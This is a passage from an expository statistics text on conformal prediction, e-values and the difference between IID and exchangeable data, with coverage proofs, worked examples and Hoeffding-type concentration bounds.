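where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. With 20 permutations and $\alpha=0.05$ it is $2/21$, or 9.5%. With 1,000 permutations it is only 5.1%, but $B/M$ is then exactly zero with probability $1/1001$. In a study of 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero. Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, a standard correction, does not help, because zero stays zero.

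### Split conformal prediction

The rank argument also gives valid error margins for predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the first form of conformal prediction to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, and the simpler split version to Harris Papadopoulos and co-workers in 2002. Split conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$.
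2. Fit any model $\hat f$ to the training set and choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is large when $y$ is far from what the model predicts for $x$. A common choice is the absolute error $|y-\hat f(x)|$.
3. Compute the calibration scores $S_i=s(X_i,Y_i)$ and sort them.
4. Let $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up, and let the threshold $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest calibration score. If $k$ is larger than $n$, set $\hat q=\infty$.
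5. For a new input $X_{n+1}$, return the set of all $y$ with $s(X_{n+1},y)\le\hat q$.

If the score is the absolute error, the set is the interval $\hat f(X_{n+1})\pm\hat q$. For a classifier, the score can be the negative of the label's estimated probability, so the set contains every label whose estimated probability is at least $-\hat q$.

Suppose a model predicts house prices, with $n=19$ calibration houses and $\alpha=0.1$. Then $k=0.9\times20=18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest error. If that is $31,000, the interval for a new house is the predicted price plus or minus $31,000. The 19 calibration errors leave 20 gaps, counting the ends, and the new error is equally likely to fall in each. Eighteen of the gaps lie below the threshold, so without ties the coverage is exactly $18/20$, or 90%.

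Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that marginal coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any model and any exchangeable data. The proof for the split method has three steps.

First, the scores $S_1,\dots,S_{n+1}$ are exchangeable, where $S_{n+1}=s(X_{n+1},Y_{n+1})$ is the new point's score. After training, $s$ is fixed, and applying a fixed function to exchangeable points gives exchangeable scores. It is enough that the calibration and new points are exchangeable given the training set, even if they are not independent of it. This condition always holds if the entire data set, including the training points, is exchangeable.

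Second, the set contains $Y_{n+1}$ exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is at most the $k$-th smallest of all $n+1$ scores. The method uses the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ calibration scores, but the two conditions are equivalent by counting, without any probability. $S_{n+1}$ exceeds either threshold exactly when at least $k$ scores are strictly below it, and including $S_{n+1}$ among the scores doesn't change that count because it is never below itself.

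Third, by the rank argument,

$$P(Y_{n+1}\in C)\ \ge\ \frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The rank argument doesn't require independent calibration scores, because it only compares the new score with the other scores. Independence would help if the argument had to estimate the scores' distribution from their observed frequencies, but it doesn't.

### How much the coverage can exceed the target

Without ties the coverage equals $k/(n+1)$. Rounding up adds less than 1 to $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, so

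$$1-\alpha\ \le\ P(Y_{n+1}\in C)\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1}.$$

A more obvious threshold would be the smallest score that covers 90% of the calibration set, at position $\lceil0.9\,n\rceil$. The table compares this threshold with the conformal one, assuming no ties.

| Calibration points | Conformal position | Coverage | Position $\lceil0.9\,n\rceil$ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 90.9% | 9th | 81.8% |
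| 19 | 18th | 90.0% | 18th | 90.0% |
| 20 | 19th | 90.5% | 18th | 85.7% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 90th | 89.1% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.01% | 900th | 89.9% |

With fewer than nine calibration points, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage, so the method returns every possible $y$. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 points.

When scores tie, coverage can be much higher than the target. For instance, if every score is the same, the prediction set always contains the true answer. *Conformal Prediction* (Zeni, Fontana and Vantini, 2020) describes a version that breaks ties at random and has an error probability of exactly $\alpha$.

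The upper bound limits how often the intervals contain the true answer, not how wide they are. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals are wide, but they still contain the true answer about 90% of the time.

### Full conformal prediction

Holding out points for calibration leaves fewer to train the model, which is a problem when data are scarce. If we train on all $n$ points, we can't use their errors as calibration scores, because a model usually fits its training points better than new ones. For example, a model that memorises the training data has zero error on every training point, so its intervals would have zero width.

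Full conformal prediction solves the problem by including the new point in the training data. The new point's true answer is unknown, so the method tries every candidate $y$. For each one, it adds $(X_{n+1},y)$ to the data, fits the model to all $n+1$ points and computes their scores. It keeps $y$ if the new point's score is at most the $k$-th smallest of the other $n$ scores, with the same $k$ as before.

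Suppose the data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, with no inputs, and the model predicts their mean. For 80% coverage, $k=0.8\times5=4$, so we keep a candidate unless its error is larger than all four others. With the candidate 10, the mean is 6 and the errors are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so we keep 10. With 11, the mean is 6.2, and the candidate's error of 4.8 exceeds the largest of the others, 4.2, so we reject 11. Testing every candidate this way gives the interval from 0 to 10. Using the mean of the original four numbers, 5, and their largest error, 3, would give only the interval from 2 to 8.

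The coverage proof considers only the candidate that equals the true answer, $y=Y_{n+1}$, because the other candidates affect the size of the set but not whether it contains the truth. With this candidate, all $n+1$ points used to fit the model are real and exchangeable. If the fitting procedure ignores the order of the data, reordering the points leaves the model unchanged and reorders the scores in the same way. The scores are therefore exchangeable, and the rest of the proof is the same as for the split method.

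These scores are dependent even if the data are IID, because each score comes from a model fitted to all the points. In the example, the five differences from the mean add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth. A proof that required independent scores would therefore not apply here, whether the data are IID or only exchangeable.

The fit must ignore the order of the points, or the coverage guarantee can fail. Suppose a procedure memorises the first $n$ points and ignores the last one. The first $n$ scores are then zero, and the method rejects every candidate except the one the model predicts. If $Y$ is continuous, the coverage is zero, even for IID data. The memorising model from before satisfies the condition if it memorises all $n+1$ points. Every score is then zero for every candidate, so the method keeps them all, and the prediction set is valid but uninformative. Split conformal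 prediction doesn't need this condition, because training uses neither the calibration points nor the new point.

Full conformal prediction is also a permutation test in disguise. For each candidate, let

$$p^y=\frac{1+\#\{i\le n:\ S_i^y\ge S_{n+1}^y\}}{n+1},$$

where $S_i^y$ is the score of point $i$ in the fit that includes $(X_{n+1},y)$. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is the p-value of a permutation test whose statistic is the score of the last point, and that the prediction set contains exactly the candidates with $p^y>\alpha$. The 1 in the numerator again counts the actual ordering. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the score function does not change with the candidate. It needs one model fit, whereas the full method in principle needs one for every possible answer.

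### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new points. Suppose 80% of patients are adults and 20% are children. Coverage of 97.5% for adults and 60% for children meets the guarantee, since $0.8\times0.975+0.2\times0.6=0.9$. A doctor who treats only children therefore can't rely on 90% coverage.

Predictions that share a calibration set also tend to succeed or fail together. With 19 calibration points and the 18th smallest score as the threshold, the first new score falls below the threshold with probability $18/20$. If it does, there are now 21 gaps, of which 19 are below the threshold, so the second prediction is also right with probability $19/21$. Continuing in this way, the chance that $m$ predictions are all right is

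$$\frac{18\cdot19}{(18+m)(19+m)}.$$

The probability that all 50 predictions are right is 7.3%, compared with 0.5% for 50 independent predictions with 90% coverage. The probabilities differ because all 50 predictions share one threshold, which is sometimes higher than needed and sometimes too low. Training-conditional coverage therefore varies from one calibration set to another.

The average over new points also stops being relevant when someone selects which points to look at. A chemist might predict the activity of thousands of compounds but use the intervals only for those that look most promising. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) points out that the selected compounds are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. It therefore calibrates only on a subset of that data that remains exchangeable with the new point after selection.

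### Choosing between models

A common way to lose the guarantee is to use the calibration set for choosing a model as well. Suppose two models have error distributions that are equally good and independent of each other. We calibrate both on the same 19 points and keep the one with the narrower interval. Each model alone has 90% coverage, but the coverage of the chosen one is

$$\int_0^1\big(1-19x^{18}+18x^{19}\big)^2dx\ \approx\ 86.4\%.$$

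The expression in brackets is the probability that one model's threshold has coverage above $x$, and its square is the probability that both do. Choosing the narrower interval favours whichever model happened to have small errors on these 19 points, but that chance advantage does not carry over to the new point. Although the data are IID and therefore exchangeable, the choice depends on the calibration points but not on the new one, so after the choice the new score is no longer exchangeable with the others.

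In the worst case, always picking the smallest of several conformal sets gives a set that never contains the true answer. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $K$ methods in which, for each new point, one method picked at random returns the empty set and the others return every possible answer. With $K=10$, each method is right 90% of the time, but the smallest set is always empty and so never right. Running each method at error level $\alpha/K$ would restore the guarantee, because the chance that any of them misses is then at most $\alpha$, however dependent they are, but the sets would be much larger.

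Realistic coverage losses are smaller and depend on how many models are compared. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) ran simulations in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* with a 90% coverage target, keeping the model with the narrowest intervals. With two models and 100 calibration points, coverage was between 88% and 90%. With 200 models and 50 calibration points, it fell to 80 or 81%. On real protein structure data, with 400 models and 500 calibration points, coverage was 88.1%.

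The simplest fix is to choose the model on one part of the calibration set and compute the threshold on the other. Liang and colleagues avoid splitting by including the choice of model in the fitting step of full conformal prediction. For each candidate $y$, they add the new point to the calibration data and choose the model using all $n+1$ points. The choice then doesn't depend on the order of the points, so coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ again follows from exchangeability alone. An earlier correction, which assumes IID data, lowers $\alpha$ to allow for the worst possible effect of the choice. In Liang and colleagues' simulations with 100 calibration points, it gave infinitely wide intervals even for two models. On the protein data, their own method had 89.9% coverage and an average width of 14.18. Splitting had 90.2% coverage and an average width of 14.44, and choosing the model without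 any correction gave an average width of 13.56.

The coverage level must also be fixed in advance. Someone who finds the 95% intervals too wide and switches to 80% has chosen $\alpha$ using the data, so the 80% guarantee no longer applies. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) allows such a choice by using bounds on the score distribution that hold for every level at once.

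## Does assuming IID give sharper predictions?

Assuming IID instead of exchangeability usually makes predictions only slightly sharper. Suppose a factory has made 99 sound parts in a row, and we want to rule out that the next one is defective. We can do so at a given error level if the probability of the sequence "99 sound parts, then a defective one" is no higher than that level. Under exchangeability the probability can be as high as 1%, which happens when exactly one of the 100 parts is defective and is equally likely to be in any position. Under IID with defect rate $p$ it is $p(1-p)^{99}$, which is largest at $p=1/100$, where it is about 0.37%. IID therefore lets us make the same prediction at an error level about 2.7 times smaller.

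In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik assumed IID data but noticed that their method, the first form of conformal prediction, used only exchangeability. They left open whether a predictor could gain from the stronger IID assumption. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman showed in 2003 that any gain is limited. They used the algorithmic theory of randomness started by Kolmogorov and Martin-Löf, so their result contained unspecified constants, and the gain could still have been a factor of a thousand. Vovk removed the constants in 2025.

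### E-values

Vovk's argument measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is the payout of a £1 bet against a hypothesis. The bet must be fixed before the data arrive, and its expected payout must be at most £1 under every distribution that the hypothesis allows. In symbols, an e-value against IID is a function $E\ge0$ of the data with

$$\int E\,dQ^{n+1}\le 1\quad\text{for every } Q,$$

where the data are $n$ training examples and one new example. An e-value against exchangeability must satisfy the same bound for every exchangeable distribution.

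A large payout is evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the payout reaches £20 with probability at most 1/20, since otherwise the expected payout would exceed £1. So $1/E$, where $E$ is the payout in pounds, is a valid p-value. Unlike p-values, e-values have the advantage that averaging several of them always gives another e-value, because expectations can be averaged.

Gammerman and colleagues already used e-values in 1998, under the name "measures of impossibility", and explained them as prizes in a fair lottery. According to *Conformal e-prediction* (Vovk, 2020), conformal prediction grew out of this method. The 1998 version used a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on some of the training examples, called support vectors. For each candidate label, the method adds the new example to the data and refits the classifier. If the new example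 is a support vector, the e-value against that label is $n+1$ divided by the number of support vectors. Otherwise it is zero. This is fair under exchangeability. If 80 of 800 examples, including the new one, are support vectors, the new one is among them with probability 1/10, in which case a £1 bet pays £10. With 800 handwritten digits for training, telling 2s from 7s gave e-values of about 10 against the rejected label.

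### Separating the bag from the order

Any e-value against IID is the product of two e-values. One measures evidence that the bag of unordered examples did not come from IID draws. The other measures evidence against exchangeability. Let $z$ be the whole data sequence, and let $\bar E(z)$ be the average of $E$ over all $(n+1)!$ orderings of $z$. Then

$$E(z)\;=\;\bar E(z)\,\times\,\frac{E(z)}{\bar E(z)}.$$

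The equation itself is trivial, so the proof only has to check that both factors are e-values of the right kind.

The first factor depends only on the bag. Reordering IID data doesn't change their distribution, so each term in the average has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the average. For the second factor, fix the bag. Averaged over its orderings, $E/\bar E$ is $\bar E/\bar E=1$, and under exchangeability all orderings are equally likely, so the expected payout is 1. (If $\bar E$ is zero, $E$ is zero for every ordering, and we can set the second factor to 1.)

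Conversely, multiplying a bag e-value against IID by an e-value against exchangeability gives an e-value against IID. Once the bag is fixed, the e-value against exchangeability averages at most 1, so multiplying by it can't raise the expected value.

In the factory example, a bet that pays only if 99 sound parts precede a defective one can pay 270.5 under IID (1 divided by 0.37%). Its average payout over the 100 possible positions of the defective part is 2.705, which is the evidence from the bag. The remaining factor of 100 is the evidence from the order, and it is the most the bet can pay under exchangeability.

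### How much a false label gains from IID

A predictor excludes a candidate label $y$ if the data with that label, $z^y$, provide strong enough evidence against the assumption. Good predictors have large e-values for false labels. We can turn an IID predictor $E$ into one that is valid under exchangeability by keeping only the second factor, $E(z^y)/\bar E(z^y)$. If $E$ ignores the order of the training examples, as most predictors do, the result is a conformal predictor based on e-values.

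The conversion divides the evidence against $y$ by $\bar E(z^y)$, the evidence that the bag is not IID when it contains the false label. Vovk shows that this loss is small unless the true data already look non-IID. With $|\mathbf Y|$ possible labels, there is an e-value $G$ against IID, computed from the true data, such that

$$\bar E(z^y)\ \le\ e\,(|\mathbf Y|-1)\,G(z)\qquad\text{for every false label } y.$$

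Vovk (2025), in *Set and functional prediction*, gives a proof that rests on the idea that a few random label changes leave IID data IID:

1. Change each of the $n+1$ true labels with probability $1/(n+1)$, independently, to a random wrong label. If the original data are IID, the changed data are IID too, from another distribution. The expected value of $\bar E$ after the changes, $H$, is therefore an e-value against IID that depends only on the original bag.
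2. Exactly one label changes with probability $\left(1-\frac1{n+1}\right)^n$, which is at least $1/e$. So $H\ge A/e$, where $A$ is the average of $\bar E$ when we pick one example at random and change only its label.
3. A false prediction changes the label of the last example in particular. Let $L$ be the average of $\bar E(z^y)$ over the false labels $y$. Across all orderings, each example is last equally often, so $L$ averages to $A$, and $L/A$ is an e-value against exchangeability.
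4. By the converse above, $G=H\cdot L/A$ is an e-value against IID. It is at least $L/e$, so the average loss $L$ is at most $eG$. The loss for a single false label is at most $|\mathbf Y|-1$ times the average.

The factor $e(|\mathbf Y|-1)$ is 2.7 for two classes and 24.5 for ten. If $G=1$ and an IID predictor has an e-value of 1,000 against a false label, the conformal version has an e-value of at least 368 with two classes and at least 41 with ten. The bound is lower with ten classes because the entire gain could fall on one of the nine false labels. The average loss over all nine is still at most a factor of 2.7.

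$G$ can differ from 1, but if the data are IID, its expected value is at most 1 and it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. A bound that holds with 95% probability is therefore 20 times weaker, which gives a factor of 54 for two classes.

The constant $e$ cannot be smaller. In the factory example, suppose the 100th part is sound. The false label "defective" puts one defective part in the bag, and the conformal version loses a factor of 2.705 as a result. This factor approaches $e$ as the number of parts grows. The true data cannot look non-IID here, because a process that never makes defective parts is certain to produce 100 sound ones.

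An IID predictor might also use the order of its training examples. Averaging its e-values over the possible orders makes it conformal, and for two classes this loses one more factor like $G$ but no further constant. Vovk (2026), in *Universality of conformal prediction under the assumption of randomness*, therefore calls conformal predictors universal, meaning that other predictors that are valid for IID data can improve on them only to a limited extent.

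### Spotting anomalies

The bound allows a large gain when $G$ is large, so assuming IID can help much more if the true data are strange. Suppose 19 draws from the numbers 1 to 20 have all been different. If the next draw were the missing number, every number would have appeared exactly once, as with the shuffled cards. Under IID, the probability of this is at most 1 in 43 million, so an IID predictor can exclude the missing number at an extremely small error level, while exchangeability alone gives no reason to exclude it.

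This does not contradict the result for classification, because the probability of drawing 19 different numbers in 19 draws under IID is at most 1 in 2.2 million. With 20 labels the bound is $19eG$, so $G$ must be at least 830,000 for the gain to be this large.

Vovk therefore separates ordinary prediction from anomaly detection. In ordinary prediction we assume that the true data are IID, so we rarely see data with a large $G$. In anomaly detection we see the new example with its label and ask whether it fits the others. The data may well not be IID, and the purpose is to find that out. An IID detector can use evidence from the bag as well as the order, and for a fixed number of observations the bag can supply nearly all the evidence.

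### Regression

If the label is a number, such as a house price, there are infinitely many false labels and the factor $e(|\mathbf Y|-1)$ is useless. But the bound on the average loss still holds. We chose false labels uniformly in the proof above, and Vovk shows that any other distribution works, even one that depends on the new example. For a house that sold for 300,000 dollars, we might choose false prices from a bell curve around that figure. If $G=1$, the average loss over these prices is at most a factor of $e$, so at most about 2.7% of them have a loss of 100-fold or more.

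An IID predictor could still gain a lot over a conformal predictor on a narrow range of prices, such as those near the end of a prediction interval. Suppose the upper limit of the IID predictor's interval is 40,000 dollars above the true price, and the predictor has an e-value of 1,000 against every price beyond that limit. For predictors that treat higher prices as stranger, Vovk derives a lower bound on the conformal e-values. The bound is zero just above the limit and, with $G=1$ and exponentially distributed false prices, about 20 at 80,000 dollars above the true price. Vovk calls this bound very weak, and the weakness may be due more to the proof than to conformal prediction. Whether an IID method can produce usefully shorter intervals remains open.

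### Converting p-values to e-values and back

Most conformal predictors use p-values, and comparing them through e-values adds a further loss. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, $\delta p^{\delta-1}$ turns a p-value $p$ into an e-value, and $1/E$ turns an e-value back into a p-value. An IID p-value $p$ for a false label thus guarantees a conformal p-value of at most

$$\frac{e\,(|\mathbf Y|-1)\,G}{\delta}\;p^{\,1-\delta}.$$

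The table uses the best $\delta$ for each $p$ and sets $G=1$.

| IID p-value | As an e-value | Conformal p-value at most, 2 classes | Conformal p-value at most, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 53 | 0.051 | 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | 26,600 | 0.00010 | 0.00092 |

With ten classes, a p-value of 0.001 gives almost no guarantee after the conversions, though the actual loss can be much smaller. For the factory's p-value of 0.37%, the formula guarantees only that the conformal p-value is at most 15%, but it is actually 1%. Vovk lists comparing the p-values directly, without converting to e-values, as an open problem.

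### The floor on conformal p-values

A conformal p-value includes the new example in its count, so it is at least $1/(n+1)$, or $1/(m+1)$ for split conformal prediction with $m$ calibration points. A 99% guarantee therefore needs at least 99 points. Choosing a different score doesn't lower this minimum, because each of $n+1$ different examples is equally likely to rank last. Breaking ties at random, including the new example's tie with itself, gives smaller p-values under exchangeability, but the prediction then depends partly on a random number, which many users dislike.

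The same counting argument limits conformal e-values to $n+1$. Together with the bound for classification, it also limits IID predictors that ignore the order of the training data. With 99 training examples and two classes, their e-value against a false label is at most $100\,e\,G$, or about 272 if $G=1$. The factory example reaches 270.5.

Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, constructs split predictors that use IID to get below the floor. Take a model of house prices with 19 calibration houses. Before looking at them, we decide to call an error "large" if it exceeds 40,000 dollars. Suppose none of the 19 errors turns out to be large. If a new error is large with probability $p$, the chance of 19 small errors followed by a large one is $p(1-p)^{19}$, which is at most

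$$\frac{19^{19}}{20^{20}}\approx1.89\%.$$

So any price more than 40,000 dollars from the prediction gets a p-value of 1.89%, compared with 5% for the conformal method. If some calibration errors are large, the p-values are:

| Large errors among 19 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Using IID | 1.89% | 4.35% | 7.18% | 10.26% |

At the 2% error level, the IID method returns the interval of plus or minus $40,000 if no calibration error is large. Otherwise, it returns every possible price. Its coverage is at least 98%, averaged over both cases. The conformal method cannot return a finite interval at this level with 19 calibration points.

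The drawback is a cruder prediction, because the calibration houses affect only the confidence in the interval, never its width. If all 19 errors were below 10,000 dollars, ordinary conformal prediction would give a much narrower 95% interval.

We can avoid this drawback by using the large-error rule only to correct an ordinary conformal predictor. We change the conformal p-value from 5% to 1.89% when all calibration errors are small and the candidate's error is large, and otherwise keep it. The new p-value is still valid under IID. At error levels below 5%, a rejection can happen only in this case, whose probability we have just bounded. At levels of 5% or more, nothing changes, because the conformal method already rejected the same candidates. The corrected predictor is never worse than the original and sometimes better. Vovk concludes that every nontrivial split conformal predictor is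 inadmissible under IID, meaning that some other valid predictor dominates it.

Vovk also applies the correction at many thresholds at once, which usually improves the p-value for any data. But the improvement is often small. If $K$ of the $m$ calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the conformal p-value is $(K+1)/(m+1)$. When $K$ is 1 or more, this method can lower it to $K/(m+1)$ at best. With 999 calibration points, a p-value of 5% becomes 4.9% at best. The gain is substantial only when $K$ is very small, and the full factor of $e$ is rare. Because the improved predictors are also more complicated and harder to compute, Vovk does not recommend replacing conformal predictors with them.

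## Do averages of exchangeable data settle on the expected value?

Averages of IID data settle on the expected value of a single observation, but averages of exchangeable data need not. If the data are infinitely exchangeable, their average settles on the mean of the mixture component that produced them, as fast as it would under IID. That mean can be far from the expected value, and more data will not reduce the difference between them.

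### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published the standard bound for averages in 1963. Suppose $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are IID with mean $\mu$ and lie between 0 and 1, and let $\bar X_n$ be their average. Then for every $t>0$,

$$P\big(|\bar X_n-\mu|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 1,000 tosses of a coin and $t=0.05$, the bound is $2e^{-5}$, or about 1.3%. The share of heads is therefore within 5 percentage points of the coin's probability of heads at least 98.6% of the time, whatever that probability is.

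The proof bounds the chance that the average is too high. The same argument bounds the chance that it is too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

1. Pick any $\lambda>0$. The average exceeds $\mu$ by at least $t$ exactly when $e^{\lambda\sum(X_i-\mu)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda nt}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most $e^{-\lambda nt}\,E\big[e^{\lambda\sum(X_i-\mu)}\big]$.
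2. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For independent variables, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so
$$E\Big[e^{\lambda\sum(X_i-\mu)}\Big]=\prod_{i=1}^n E\Big[e^{\lambda(X_i-\mu)}\Big].$$
3. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, because $X_i$ lies in an interval of length 1. This is Hoeffding's lemma, which concerns one variable at a time.
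4. The bound is now $e^{-\lambda nt+n\lambda^2/8}$, and $\lambda=4t$ turns it into $e^{-2nt^2}$.

Only step 2 uses independence, and no step requires the observations to be identically distributed. *A Sharper Hoeffding Bound for Weighted Sums of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Lee and Kim, 2026) states the inequality for independent variables that may have different distributions. If their means differ, $\mu$ becomes the average of those means.

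Step 2 fails for the unidentified coin, which lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. With $\lambda=1$ and two tosses, the product on the right is 1.27, but the expected value on the left is 1.37. With 100 tosses, the product is about 165,000 and the expected value is about $3.5\times10^{15}$.

Another proof of Hoeffding's inequality reveals the observations one at a time and tracks the predicted average. Under independence, each new observation can move the prediction by at most $1/n$. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, point out that this fails under exchangeability, because an observation is also evidence about the component, so it changes the predictions for all later observations. Before 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, we expect 500 heads, and a head on the first toss raises this to 500.5. For the unidentified coin,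 a head on the first toss raises the expected number from 500 to $1+999\times0.68$, or about 680.

### Three targets for an average

An average of exchangeable data can be compared with three different quantities:

- The *overall expected value* $E[X_1]$ averages over all the components. For the unidentified coin it is 0.5.
- The *component mean* is the expected value under the component that produced the data. Here it is 0.2 or 0.8.
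- The *finite-population mean* $\bar X_N$ is the average of a longer list of $N$ observations that includes the $n$ we have seen, such as the share of heads in 2,000 tosses when we have seen only the first 1,000.

Under IID, the overall expected value equals the component mean, and the finite-population mean approaches this value as $N$ grows. For the unidentified coin they differ, as the table shows for an average of 1,000 tosses.

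| Target | Its value | Chance of missing it by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Overall expected value | 0.5 | Almost 100% |
| Component mean | 0.2 or 0.8 | At most 1.3% |
| Mean of all 2,000 tosses | Close to 0.2 or 0.8 | At most 0.009% |

### The overall expected value

If the tosser holds the 0.8 coin, the probability that the share of heads in 1,000 tosses is 0.55 or lower is at most $e^{-125}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. The 0.2 coin is just as unlikely to give a share of 0.45 or higher. The share of heads therefore almost never comes within 0.05 of 0.5.

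The variance of the average shows why more tosses don't help. Given the coin, one toss has variance $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, and averaging divides this by $n$. The heads probability itself varies between the coins with variance 0.09, and averaging leaves that part untouched:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X_n)=\frac{0.16}{n}+0.09.$$

The average of $n$ tosses of a fair coin has variance $0.25/n$, which is below 0.09 at $n=3$. The average of a million tosses of the unidentified coin is therefore a slightly worse estimate of 0.5 than the average of three tosses of a fair coin.

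*Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables* (Gottschling and Caprio, 2026) gives an example in which one of two coins, one with two heads and the other with two tails, is picked at random and tossed repeatedly. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the average is either 1 or 0 from the first toss onwards, so it always stays 0.5 away from the expected value of 0.5. Yet each toss has the same distribution as a toss of a fair coin, so the distribution of a single observation doesn't determine where the average will settle. Aaditya Ramdas and Tudor Manole proved an inequality for exchangeable data that bounds the average's distance from the overall expected value, but Gottschling and Caprio note that its margin does not shrink as the sample grows. The coin example shows that no inequality covering all exchangeable data could avoid this limitation.

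The average can still be close to the overall expected value if the components have similar means. Lin and colleagues split the error into sampling noise within the component and the difference between the component's mean and the overall expected value. For observations between 0 and 1, they show that

$$P\big(|\bar X_n-E[X_1]|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\left(\frac1{4n}+\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}\right)}\right),$$

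where $\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}$ measures how much the component means vary. It is never smaller than their variance, and for two equally likely components it equals the variance. If it is zero, the formula reduces to Hoeffding's inequality.

Suppose the two coins have heads probabilities 0.49 and 0.51, so that $\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}=0.0001$. The chance that the average of 1,000 tosses misses 0.5 by at least 0.05 is then at most 5.6%, compared with at most 1.3% under IID. A single sequence comes from only one component of the mixture, so the value of $\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}$ in the formula must be known or assumed.

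### The component mean

Gottschling and Caprio prove that Hoeffding's inequality holds unchanged for infinitely exchangeable data if the target is the component mean. If $L$ is the value on which the average eventually settles, then

$$P\big(|\bar X_n-L|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Within each component, the observations are IID with mean $L$, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Averaging over components preserves the bound, as in the earlier argument about tests.

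With $n=1{,}000$ and $t=0.05$, the bound is again 1.3%. The target here is random because it depends on the component, whereas under IID it is a fixed number.

Gottschling and Caprio caution that their result alone does not give a usable confidence interval, because the set of possible component means is generally unknown. This is true for claims about the whole set, such as its lowest and highest values, but estimating the heads probability of the coin in hand doesn't require knowing the set. The observed share of heads plus or minus 0.05 contains that probability at least 98.6% of the time, averaged over both coins.

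The marginal coverage of conformal prediction still holds when the target is random, because the method compares a new score only with other scores from the same component.

### The mean of a finite population

Even when data are only finitely exchangeable, the finite-population mean, which is the average of all $N$ values, is a suitable target. The first $n$ observations are then a sample without replacement from the bag of those values.

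Hoeffding showed in the same 1963 paper that his inequality also covers samples drawn without replacement. The expected value in step 2 of the proof is never larger for these samples than for samples drawn with replacement, which are independent.

Sampling without replacement is in fact more accurate. A high draw leaves lower values in the bag, so later draws tend to correct earlier ones, and once the bag is empty the sample average equals the population mean exactly. Serfling (1974) included this effect in the bound:

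$$P\big(|\bar X_n-\bar X_N|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{1-\frac{n-1}{N}}\right).$$

For a sample of 1,000 and $t=0.05$, the bound is 0.009% if the population has 2,000 members and 0.77% if it has 10,000. For a population of a million, it is practically the same as the IID bound of 1.3%. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) improves on Serfling's inequality and adds a version that uses the population's variance. That version is typically tighter when the variance is small, as it is for the errors of a model that is rarely wrong.

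Exchangeability can therefore give a tighter bound than IID, even though it is the weaker assumption. However, the two bounds limit the distance to different quantities. Serfling's inequality limits the distance to the average of these particular $N$ values, but does not limit how far that average is from the overall expected value.

#### Unequal weights

The advantage of drawing without replacement can disappear if the observations have unequal weights. Suppose a bag holds two tickets, marked 0 and 1, and we subtract the second draw from the first. Without replacement, the difference is always 1 or $-1$, so its variance is 1. With replacement, the draws are equal half the time, and the variance is only one half. Drawing without replacement lowers the variance of the sum of the draws but raises the variance of their difference. Comparisons between two groups have this form because one group's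 average is subtracted from the other's.

Barber (2024), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables*, shows that the loss is small for large $N$. For fixed weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and observations between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(X_i-\bar X_N)\Big|\ge t\right)\ \le\ 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{(1+\epsilon_N)\sum w_i^2}\right),$$

where $\epsilon_N=(H_N-1)/(N-H_N)$ and $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$. Without the factor $1+\epsilon_N$, this would be the IID bound. The factor is 2 for the two tickets, 1.044 for $N=100$ and 1.007 for $N=1{,}000$. If no weight is negative, Barber shows that the factor is unnecessary.

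Barber published an erratum to the paper in 2025. The inequality for arbitrary weights also follows from a stronger one by Lee and Kim, so it does not depend on the original proof. Lee and Kim have a computer-checked version of their main results. Their factor is about $1+\tfrac{3}{2N}$, or 1.015 for $N=100$. They also show that no valid factor for $N=100$ can be below 1.010, so theirs can be improved only slightly. *Concentration Inequalities for Exchangeable Tensors and Matrix-valued Data* extends Barber's bounds to tables whose rows and columns can each be reordered, such as the results of battery tests at many combinations of temperature and charging rate.

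### Which population does a test score describe?

A model's error rate on a test set is an average of ones and zeros, with a one for each mistake. The bounds above apply to it if the model was fixed before anyone looked at the test data. If we use the same data to choose the best of many models, we need a bound that holds for all of them at once.

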